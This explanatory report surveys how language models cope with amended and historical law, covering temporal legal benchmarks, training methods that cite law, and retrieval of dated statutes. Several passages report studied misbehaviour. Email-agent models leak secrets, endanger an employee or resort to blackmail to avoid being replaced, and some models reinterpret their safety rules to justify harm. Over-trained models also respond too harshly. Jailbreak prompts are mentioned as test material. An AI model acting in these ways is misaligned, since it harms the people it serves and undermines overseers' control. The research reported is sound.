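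*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked models to recite articles from three Chinese statutes as they stood at various dates between 2000 and 2025. The models were most accurate for versions from 2021 and 2022, which the paper identifies as their training cutoffs, and less accurate for earlier and later ones. *CLaw* covers every historical version of 306 Chinese statutes. The best of the ten models it tested in 2025 identified the correct article number only 59% of the time, and OpenAI's models frequently cited provisions that had been repealed or had never existed.

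### Recognising a change in the text

A model may fail to follow a change in the law even when it can read about the change. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with revised versions of Chinese criminal law. Courts had not yet decided cases under the revisions, so the researchers worked out how each revision should affect the outcome. Suppose an article punishes officials who take bribes, and a revision extends it to employees of private companies. The verdict on a company employee who took a bribe should change from not guilty to guilty, while the verdict on an official should stay the same.

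Han and colleagues tested 31 kinds of revision to an article's scope, its conditions or the sentence it prescribes. The five systems they tested were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but did much worse when it should change. Language models adapted better only to changes in the sentence. All the systems also did better when a revision was explicit than when different wording implied it, which suggests that they partly relied on matching keywords. A system that ignored every revision would pass all the tests in which the outcome should stay the same, so an average over both kinds of test could hide a failure to adapt.

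Overruled precedents provide a similar test for case law. *LegalBench*, by Guha and colleagues, includes an easy version in which a model reads one sentence and decides whether it overrules an earlier case. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on whole US Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of about 17,600 words. Each opinion expressly overruled at least one earlier decision, giving 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases.

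Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled decision in 73% of the tests and GPT-5 in 71%. Some wrong answers named only one of two overruled cases, and others named a case that the opinion only discussed. When given both names and asked whether one case had overruled the other, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 131 times that it didn't know, which is a safer mistake for someone relying on the answer.

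GPT-5 named the overruled decisions correctly in 82% of the tests with opinions from 1954 or later, but in only 35% of those with opinions from before 1882. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 17 of these older pairs. The models were given the opinions, so the experiment tests reading rather than memory. A model that has never seen the overruling decision has a harder problem, because the older opinion was written before that decision.

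### Why old law persists

A model's training data usually contains much more about an old rule than about its replacement. Textbooks, court decisions, model letters and advice columns have had years to repeat the German requirement of a signed letter. If 2,000 documents in the training data mention the signature and 20 mention email, the model will associate a tenant's objection more strongly with a signature. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, adds that training data may cover a statute's revision history poorly, so a model may not learn that one version replaced another.

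The old documents also rarely contain a warning that they are out of date. A 2023 article about tenants' objections doesn't mention that the rule will change in 2025, and its publisher may never update it. People address this problem with official records of which law replaced which, but those records have gaps, and models can rely on them too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this reliance with technical standards for the internet. Four models checked answers that cited an old standard, with summaries of both the old standard and its replacement in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the replacement in 23 of 24 cases, but in only 1 when the prompt also included a faulty record listing the old standard as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 cases to 9.

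When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 recovered most of the detections they had lost, but both also wrongly flagged more standards that were still valid. Changes to statutes may be harder to detect, because a legislature often replaces one sentence rather than a whole document.

Deleting old law from the training data would not solve the problem, because courts generally still apply it to what people did before the new law took effect. Suppose a Californian asks today whether a landlord broke state law by refusing a housing voucher in November 2019, shortly before the state's new definition of source of income took effect. The answer depends on the earlier definition.

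### When the old version is the right one

A model choosing between versions of a law must identify the legally relevant event and check which version was in force when it happened. It must also look for exceptions. Many countries apply a new criminal law to earlier acts if the new law is more lenient. In China, courts can apply the Civil Code of 2021 to some earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law.

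The dates in a case can be misleading about which law applies. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guarantee signed in 2016 that came before a court in 2023. The Civil Code had replaced the older statutes by then, but the guarantee could still fall under the old law.

Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the Code and half the statutes it replaced. They gave nine models samples of these cases, without the courts' reasoning, and asked which provisions applied and in which version. The score for each case was

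score = provisions that the court and the model both cite, in the same version / provisions that either of them cites.

For example, suppose the court cites two old provisions. The model cites one of them correctly, gives the new version of the other and adds an irrelevant third. The court and the model agree on one provision out of three, so the score is 1/3.

With reasoning modes on where available, all nine models averaged above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Code where an earlier statute applied. The models did well when Huang and colleagues separately tested much of the knowledge these cases require. Shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models chose correctly at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions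 about which law applies to past events.

The models did much better on old-law cases when given a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them. The reminder did not give the answer. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score on these cases rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 0.01 to 0.11. A developer could easily add such a reminder to a system prompt, though most models would still get most of the old-law provisions wrong.

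Prior and colleagues found the same difficulty in German law. One of their questions concerns a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge. The order was unlawful because police could not do this in such cases until August 2017. Without outside texts, ChatGPT-5.2 applied the right version of the law on 35% of 113 such questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 15% and DeepSeek v3.2 on 12%. The models did only slightly better on more recent events than on older ones, so this study gives weaker evidence of a general preference for new law.

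The preference for new law and the continued use of old law after an amendment could have the same cause, even though the two findings seem to conflict. If a model applies the law it learned as current to events at any date, it will use an outdated rule for events after its cutoff and an overly recent one for events long before. None of these studies varied the training data to test this explanation. If this explanation is right, instructing a model to use the newest version it learned would not help with amendments after the cutoff and would cause more mistakes about past events.

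## Training a model on rules that cite the law

Most developers that publish a specification use it mainly in training, to write or score the examples the model learns from. When a rule refers to the law, the people or programs that write or score those examples must determine what the law forbids.

A model can learn different lessons from the same examples. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline a hundred requests for Californian housing advertisements that contain the words "no Section 8". The model may learn to check a state's list of protected characteristics before it writes any housing advertisement. It may instead learn only to avoid that phrase, or to avoid anything that seems unkind to poor tenants. Each of these habits gives the right answer on all hundred requests. They would give different answers in a state that allows the phrase, or if California changed its law again,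 because only a model that checks the law would change its answer.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harm without asking people to label harmful answers. The model first learned from its own corrected answers, then from another model's comparisons between answers.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. One user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
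2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. In the wifi example, it must find ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. It replies that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and is "possibly illegal".
3. The model rewrites its answer to remove the problem. The researchers repeat the criticism and rewriting, four times for each request.
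4. They pair the original requests with the rewritten answers and fine-tune a model on the pairs, which means training it further on these chosen examples.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the less harmful one under a random principle.
6. The researchers use these choices, along with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

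In the wifi example, the only reference to the law is the word "illegal". The researchers give the model no statute and name no country, so its criticism depends on what it learned about the law in earlier training. That is enough for hacking, which many countries prohibit. For the voucher advertisement, the model would have to apply California's definition of source of income, and any mistake would end up in the training examples.

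Step 4 also leaves out the criticism and the principle, so the new model is trained only on a request and a rewritten answer. Sometimes the rewritten answer gives a legal reason, as in the wifi example, where it warns of legal trouble. Otherwise, nothing in the training example shows the rule behind the answer, or whether the original answer was illegal or merely rude.

Bai and colleagues noticed that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With their larger models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. If the aim is to make a model less toxic, an inaccurate criticism does little damage as long as the answer improves. It matters more with a legal category, because the reason for an answer determines what the model should do in the next case. If the model wrongly treated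 a landlord's request for "no smokers" as illegal, it would write a polite refusal, and no step in the process would check that refusal against housing law.

The comparison stage can also hide doubt about how the law applies. When the comparing model reasoned step by step, it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%, so Bai and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This improved the results, but it means a clear crime and a borderline case can end up with nearly the same label. Too much reinforcement learning also made the model respond too harshly to harmful requests, which in a legal setting would encourage scope drift.

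Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally for research and suggested that later versions depend partly on where a company offers the model. A German version could replace "illegal" with "illegal in Germany", but the model writing the criticisms would still need to have learned German law.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that Constitutional AI uses a specification only to make labels, so the trained model never learns the text. OpenAI developed its own method for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It works as follows:

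1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy in the system prompt and has the model answer a set of requests. The model refers to the policy in its chain of thought.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the system prompt from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. The model now has to recall the policy from memory.
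5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same scoring model providing the rewards.

This is closer to consulting a rule, because the model recalls the text of OpenAI's policy and applies it to the request. But if that policy forbids help with "illegal" acts without specifying which acts are illegal, memorising it does not teach the model the law.

In an example OpenAI published from its o1 model, a user asks in a simple code how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot trace them. The model decodes the message, cites the policy on illicit behaviour, and writes that running such a site "might not be illegal" but that hiding from the police suggests something illegal. It concludes that the user wants to know how to break the law, and refuses. The excerpt does not address which country the user is in or which offence they might commit, though OpenAI cut parts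 of the reasoning. The refusal may be correct under OpenAI's policy, which can be stricter than the law, but the legal analysis is weak because it moves from suspicion to a conclusion without naming a law.

A developer could add the statute to the system prompt in step 2, next to the policy. The model would then learn to recall the statute as well, but only as it stood when the developer made the examples. To teach the model to consult current law, the developer would need examples in which it looks the law up. OpenAI's account of the method describes recall from memory but does not mention such lookups.

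Other researchers have trained a weaker model on reasoning written by a stronger one, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also does. If the examples involved legal questions, the weaker model would copy the stronger one's mistakes about the law. It could also copy an outdated rule if the stronger model had an earlier training cutoff.

OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The company considers deliberative alignment helpful but not a complete solution.

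### Training on documents about the specification

A newer approach tries to teach a model the reasons for a behaviour before training it on the behaviour itself. The developer has a model write thousands of documents that discuss the specification, trains the new model on them, and then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. The documents resemble ordinary training data. Those in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* include invented news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters.

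In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that such documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different specification. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie. When asked about other subjects, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other gave more pro-American answers about politics and culture.

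The hundred Californian advertisements are ambiguous in the same way. A developer could write documents explaining that the model should decline them because of California's list of protected characteristics, and that other states have different lists. The cheese experiment suggests that this could help the model learn the legal reason instead of learning to decline any advertisement containing the phrase, though Li and colleagues did not test this with a statute.

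In a test of more serious behaviour, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Qwen2.5-32B did something harmful 68% of the time before training, 5% after training on both documents and examples, and 48% after a version of deliberative alignment. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 54%, 7% and 14%. The version of deliberative alignment included only the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's method, without reinforcement learning, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to that method. Qwen3-32B's rate also came close to zero when it was trained on far more examples without the documents.

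Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. When it contained only five rules with no explanation, some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time, compared with 12% when the specification had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the purpose of each rule. "Comply with applicable laws" is also a rule without an explanation, so a developer that uses it might get better results by explaining why the law matters and how the model should find it.

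Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on reasons had a similar advantage over training on verdicts alone. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI model had declined to do something unethical, but this reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. They then made new examples using a system prompt that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the prompt before training. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The most effective prompt included instructions to respect "established societal rules and norms" and to oppose deviating from regulations, but it named no regulation.

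The approach also works on at least one large commercial model from another company, Gemini 3 Flash. The post *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning the model on conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations. But these projects all taught values or traits, so a model trained this way may be more willing to follow the law but still has to learn what the law is from other sources.

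### Statutory AI

A developer can avoid part of this problem by using the law itself as the constitution. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 articles of the French Penal Code, which they chose by hand and translated into English. The articles covered discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and the fraudulent abuse of a vulnerable person.

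Gemini 2.5 Flash first assigns each request to one or more themes. The model under test answers the request without guidance. It then receives the articles for those themes and must assess whether its answer could lead to a violation of any of them, "even minimally". Finally, it rewrites the answer, citing the articles where appropriate.

Delage and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests so that a model will answer them. They compared their method with the critique and revision steps of Constitutional AI, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5 labeled harmful.

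| Model | Original answers | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a stricter judge, but it also rated fewer answers harmful after Statutory AI than after Constitutional AI for all three models. For Mistral 7B, for example, the share was 30.3% after Statutory AI and 42.8% after Constitutional AI. With 1,000 requests, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Statutory AI also took less than half the time, because it used one round of criticism and revision per answer instead of four.

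Delage and colleagues did no training, so their experiment doesn't test whether training can teach a model the law. They applied both methods to already trained models, with the relevant articles in the prompt. A model that produced a lawful answer this way would have learned nothing for the next conversation. They leave fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to future work.

It is also hard to attribute the improvement to the legal text, because the two methods used different instructions, and those for Statutory AI were much stricter. The model had to remove anything that could encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, even in fiction. It also had to be kind, educational and empathetic, because early versions had seemed almost rude. A model with these instructions and no French law might have done just as well. Delage and colleagues say that the full articles seemed to help, especially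 with weaker models, but they report no experiment that gave a model only the names of the themes.

The classification step may have helped too. Identifying that a disguised request concerns fraud removes most of the disguise. Delage and colleagues attribute the success mainly to correct identification of the harm. When people checked the classification of 278 of the requests, precision was at least 82% and recall at least 95% in every category. But the main test left out requests that fitted none of the five themes, about a fifth of the collection. Constitutional AI's general principles cover many of those requests, while Statutory AI has no articles for them.

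The judges decided whether answers were harmful, not whether they were illegal. For confidential information, the only article supplied was 226-13, which punishes people who reveal a secret entrusted to them through their position, profession or a temporary assignment, such as a doctor who discloses a diagnosis. If a user asks for a former partner's new address, a model could refuse and cite this article. The judges would probably approve because the refusal prevents harm, but the article doesn't cover tracking someone down, though another French law might.

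Discrimination raises a similar problem. Article 225-1 defines it as distinguishing between people on listed grounds. Article 225-2, which Delage and colleagues did not include, lists the punishable acts, such as refusing to hire someone or to supply a service. Without Article 225-2, a model could call an insulting joke criminal discrimination, even though French law deals with insults and incitement to hatred elsewhere.

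The judges may also have favoured the legal method for its style. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to reward answers that explained the law. Both judges also referred to Statutory AI by name in their published comments, so the judging was apparently not blind to the method. Delage and colleagues did not report how often either method wrongly refused a harmless request. Their results are good evidence that a strict, targeted revision makes a jailbroken answer safer, but they don't establish that the models applied the Penal Code correctly.

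### The Compliance Reasoner

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) went further by training a model on legal verdicts. The model, Compliance Reasoner, is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It decides whether an AI system's conduct is permitted or prohibited under the EU's AI Act or General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Hu and colleagues made their cases from the text of the AI Act and the GDPR. A program split each law into its chapters, articles and clauses, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one prohibited and one permitted case for each provision. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR, and they kept half of each set for testing. They first fine-tuned the small model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

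In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers each case five times, and a program gives each answer the reward

R = F(C + 1/9).

F is 1 if the answer has the required format, and C is 1 if the verdict matches the label; otherwise each is 0. An answer in the right format gets a reward of 10/9 if its verdict is correct and 1/9 if it is wrong, and an answer in the wrong format gets 0. Training then compares each reward with the average for the five answers. If three verdicts are right and two are wrong, each right answer scores 0.4 above the average and each wrong one 0.6 below it, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the right ones.

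Hu and colleagues define a valid verdict as one that identifies the relevant provisions and applies them correctly, but their reward depends only on the verdict and the format. A properly formatted answer that cites the wrong article therefore earns the full reward if its verdict is correct.

The table gives the accuracy on the test cases, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
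|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added about 27 correct answers out of 842 on the AI Act and eight out of 506 on the GDPR. Even the final model was wrong on a third of the AI Act cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might do better.

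A more basic problem is that the labels are a doubtful standard. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote every case to be either prohibited or permitted, but when it later judged the test cases, it agreed with those labels only 59% of the time for the AI Act and 64% for the GDPR. Either the cases often lack the facts that would decide the answer, or DeepSeek-V3.1 could not apply the law to its own stories. Three doctoral students scored a sample of 100 cases above 95% for plausibility, relevance and agreement with the regulations, but Hu and colleagues do not report a separate legal check of the verdicts.

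The trained model may therefore have learned how DeepSeek-V3.1 writes prohibited cases. If the offenders in those cases usually ignore a warning from a colleague, for example, a model could use the warning as a clue without knowing any law. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the training and test cases, and they can concern the same provision, so this shortcut would also work on the test. Cases from regulators' decisions, with the official outcomes as labels, would be a better check.

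Some provisions also make poor material for such cases. The method covers every chapter of the AI Act, including those that set up the EU's AI Office and amend older regulations on aviation and tractors. A chatbot can hardly violate an article that changes the wording of another law. When Hu and colleagues used the Compliance Reasoner to sort ordinary harmful requests by chapter, it put many of them in Chapter 13. That chapter contains the Act's final provisions, and penalties are in Chapter 12, but Hu and colleagues describe Chapter 13 as "penalties" and call the result common sense.

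To get more data, they also used the Compliance Reasoner to write new cases from existing collections of harmful requests. Another model trained on these cases would learn the law from the Compliance Reasoner, which is often wrong about it.

### Updating a model when the law changes

The Compliance Reasoner was trained on the AI Act before the Digital Omnibus amended it in July 2026, so its training cases could not include the new ban on nudification apps or the later dates for high-risk systems. To update it, a developer could retrain it, train it further on the new text, or try to edit specific facts stored in it.

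Retraining the model is the most thorough method, and automation has made it cheaper. One aim of Bai and colleagues was to let a developer change its principles without collecting new human labels. *SpecAlign* (2026) presents a system that generates training data directly from a specification, because turning such documents into training data by hand is slow, brittle and expensive.

These methods work best when the developer changes the specification. If a parliament amends a law, the words "applicable law" in the specification stay the same. A program that generates new examples from that specification will repeat the old legal judgments unless somebody also gives it the new statute. The developer therefore has to follow legislation in every relevant country, which is much of the work that a dynamic reference was supposed to save.

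Retraining also takes time, even when a company is following only its own rules. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within three months, and admits that training may lag behind. In tests against a recent version, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the difference between old and new models is due to OpenAI changing the rules after training the older ones. A test of legal compliance would have the same ambiguity, since an old model can fail because it doesn't follow the law or because the law was amended after its training.

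Old models also stay in use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but announced no change for businesses that used it in their own products. So a law firm's website could have kept using a model trained on an old version of the law after ChatGPT users had moved to a newer model.

Further training on documents about the amendment would be quicker. Some of the closest evidence on how well this works comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who taught models the content of Claude's constitution. Models trained on documents learned the facts better and made up fewer answers than models trained on conversations containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect, but suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while training on invented conversations may teach them that an assistant makes things up. For a new tenancy rule,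 the equivalent would be articles and guides explaining it, rather than only questions and answers.

A model can know a new rule without acting on it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that recalled the constitution better tended to behave better, and training on a large set of documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. But later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the models' answers to open-ended questions about their values. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed. Li and colleagues found that training on documents alone had much less effect than combining documents with examples.

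When a rule changes, a developer would need to train the model on examples of it applying the new version, as well as on descriptions of the change. Suppose a developer had trained a model to refuse jokes about foreign presidents because insulting a foreign head of state was then an offence in Germany, but the training examples did not mention this reason. Documents about the repeal might teach the model that the offence no longer exists, but it might still refuse the jokes, because nothing in its training connected the refusals to the offence.

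Amended statutes also raise a difficulty that these experiments did not cover. The constitution was mostly new information for the models, while an amendment contradicts a rule they have already learned from thousands of documents. Training must get the models to apply the new rule to current questions without forgetting the old one, which still governs many past events.

Training a model on scenarios very similar to its tests can make the training look more successful than it is. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in their tests this way, but saw little improvement in a broader audit. A developer that trained a model on 500 questions about Germany's new tenancy rule might see the same pattern. The model could answer that email is now sufficient, but still advise a tenant who asks for help with an objection to sign and post a letter.

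Editing a stored fact is more precise in principle. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues computed a change to one layer of a model that made it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, with little effect on unrelated answers. A developer might hope to replace "signed letter" with "email" in the same way.

The side effects of editing a model make it unattractive for law. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited models also changed the facts that followed from an edit. If an edit gives someone a new brother, the model should also change its answer about that person's siblings. The editing methods often failed to do this, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that long series of edits made models lose earlier edits and eventually damaged their general abilities. These experiments used models much smaller than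 today's leading ones, so the size of the damage may differ.

One amendment can require many edits. The tenancy change affects template letters, advice about proof of delivery, and whether a scanned signature is enough. If an edit completely replaced the old rule, the model would also give the wrong answer about an objection from 2024. The Digital Omnibus changed dates, definitions, an annex and a list of prohibitions at once, and an editor would have to find everything the model had learned from each.

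### The Model Spec's rule about its own versions

The "No other objectives" section in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec limits the model to goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it and from "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on". The model must ignore earlier, later and alternative versions. OpenAI introduced the section in September 2025 and placed it at the root level. The company has revised the document several times since October 2025, so the wording may have changed.

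The rule presumably protects the model from users who paste in an invented, more permissive version of its rules, such as a supposed 2027 edition that allows help with fraud. It also means that OpenAI must retrain the model to change a root-level rule, and cannot just publish a new document.

This fixes the text of the Model Spec but not the law it refers to, because the phrase "applicable legal constraints" includes laws passed later. Similarly, a tenant whose March lease requires following the house rules as amended must obey a rule added in June, though the lease itself hasn't changed. A model that refused to consider a new statute because it was trained on an older Model Spec would be wrongly treating the law as fixed along with the document.

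The distinction becomes harder to maintain if OpenAI copies a legal definition into its detailed policies. Suppose a root-level policy listed the characteristics protected in Californian housing, and the state then added another. A model trained on that policy would keep using the old list until OpenAI retrained it. A policy that only named Californian housing law would not go out of date, though the model would still have to learn about the amendment.

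The same section forbids the model to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by reporting people on its own initiative. A model that finds an illegal advertisement on a landlord's website may decline to copy it, but should not report the landlord to the housing authority. This limits the damage from outdated legal knowledge, since a model that wrongly classifies something as illegal will refuse or warn someone instead of reporting them to the police.

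A user may also tell the model that the law has changed. The claim could be true, as with the tenant in Hamburg who says that email is now enough, or it could be an attempt to get help with a crime. The rule on versions doesn't help tell these cases apart, because it concerns changes to the Model Spec, and a model relying only on its memory can't check a statute passed after its training cutoff. Because OpenAI's rule on applicable law is at the system level, the company can describe a new statute in a system message without retraining the model.

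## Giving the model the current text when it answers

Instead of retraining the model after every amendment, a developer can also use retrieval, which fetches the text of the law from a database or the web and gives it to the model when it answers. The model's answers then depend less on its training cutoff and more on whoever keeps the collection of laws up to date.

Take the tenant in Hamburg who objected to a notice to leave by email in February 2025. A model with access to a collection of dated statutes would have to:

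1. Recognise that the objection raises a question of German tenancy law.
2. Search the collection and find section 574b of the Civil Code.
3. Select the version in force in February 2025.
4. Put that version in the prompt, together with section 126b, which defines "text form".
5. Apply the provisions. An email that names its sender counts as text form, so the objection is valid.
6. Cite the section and its date, so that the tenant can check the answer.

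### Invented cases and the first search tools

Models that answered from memory made up citations, which gave lawyers a pressing reason to want retrieval. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. GPT-4 hallucinated (made false statements about the law) 58% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time.

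Legal publishers soon sold tools that searched their own databases before answering, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that the early 2024 versions of the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though less often than GPT-4. Citing a real case for a claim it did not support also counted as a hallucination.

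### Research agents in 2026

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions that practising lawyers wrote about American law. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and read whole documents. An answer passed only if it met every criterion on the lawyers' checklist (about nine on average) and every source it cited was genuine.

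The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law. It earned 85% of the available marks, which means many of its failed answers were nearly complete. But across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion.

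In another 4.3% of runs, the answer met every legal criterion and failed only because of its citations. One question was about a Virginia haulage company that wanted to stop paying the lease on two broken refrigerated trailers. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion, but cited nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight genuine authorities, but missed one criterion. Models that searched more were not generally more accurate.

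The pass rate would probably understate how well these models can follow a specification. A model deciding whether to write a landlord's advertisement needs only the right verdict rather than a complete legal memo, and the models passed 42% of the questions with six criteria or fewer but 15% of those with thirteen or more. Stronger models have also come out since June. On the other hand, the questions were plainly legal, so the models did not have to recognise that the law was relevant.

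### Finding the provision

A keyword search ranks texts by the words they share with the query. An embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and returns the texts closest to the query. According to *LegalMALR* (2026), both methods work poorly when a query lacks legal terms or involves several provisions.

The Sacramento landlord's "no Section 8" is a query of this kind. A keyword search for it could return the eighth section of many statutes, while the relevant California provision uses the words "source of income". The model can rewrite the query in legal language before searching, but only if it can already identify "Section 8" as a reference to housing vouchers.

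In their study of German amendments, Prior and colleagues also tried having the model name the relevant statute and then choose sections from its table of contents. This worked about as well as an embedding search, but both methods required the model to name the right statute first.

### Databases of dated provisions

A search engine that finds the right article can still return the wrong version. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. Since the versions are nearly identical, a search for similar text can't reliably tell them apart. A dated database solves this by storing each version with its start and end dates, so an ordinary program can select the right one.

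In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) built such a database from 32,436 versions of French tax provisions. One article, on tax-exempt income, had 94 versions. They asked eleven models 209 questions about figures that applied on particular dates. On average, the models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3% when the system searched the database and selected versions by date.

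The contrast is so large partly because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and for all but one of these the current text did not contain the answer. Most questions also named the article, and the models only had to report a figure. The experiment is good evidence that a date filter works and that models can read a number from the right text, but it doesn't measure how often current text misleads people in practice.

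Prior and colleagues used questions that required more legal reasoning. The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion from memory, with web search, and with dated statutes chosen from a table of contents.

| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendments | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendments | 24% | 63% | 83% |
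| ChatGPT-5.2, older law | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, older law | 37% | 40% | 44% |

Giving models dated statutes helped all of them, but web search helped only some. Search engines tend to favour recent pages, and models using web search did much worse on events before November 2014 than on later ones. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter from their system, its accuracy also fell substantially. Even with dated statutes, fewer than half of ChatGPT-5.1's answers on recent amendments had fully correct reasoning.

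Their program took the date from the question, which worked because the question stated when the decisive event happened. A real case may contain several dates, and a person or program has to decide which one matters. A model that is good at other reasoning may not be good at this. Huang and colleagues studied Chinese judgments and found almost no correlation between models' scores on general reasoning tests and their scores on cases under old law.

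Sometimes the current text is enough. German hospitals may perform certain operations only if they do a minimum number each year. The current rules still list the minimums for complex pancreatic surgery, which were 10 in 2022 and 2023, and 15 in 2024. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found no advantage from supplying older versions of these rules, or even from supplying the law at all, apparently because the model already knew the thresholds.

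### What the dates have to record

A single pair of dates is not always sufficient, since a provision can be in force before anyone has to obey it. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a database that stores the two periods separately. For the AI Act's duties on software that ranks job applicants, its entries would look like this:

| Version of the Act | In force | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
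| Original | 1 August 2024 to 26 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Amended | Since 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

If a firm asks on 5 December 2026 whether it must comply, the program selects the amended version, under which the duties do not yet apply. With only the "in force" column, a model might answer that they do. The design also records when each change was entered in the database, so an investigator can find out what the model would have retrieved on an earlier day, and whether a wrong answer came from the model or from an outdated entry.

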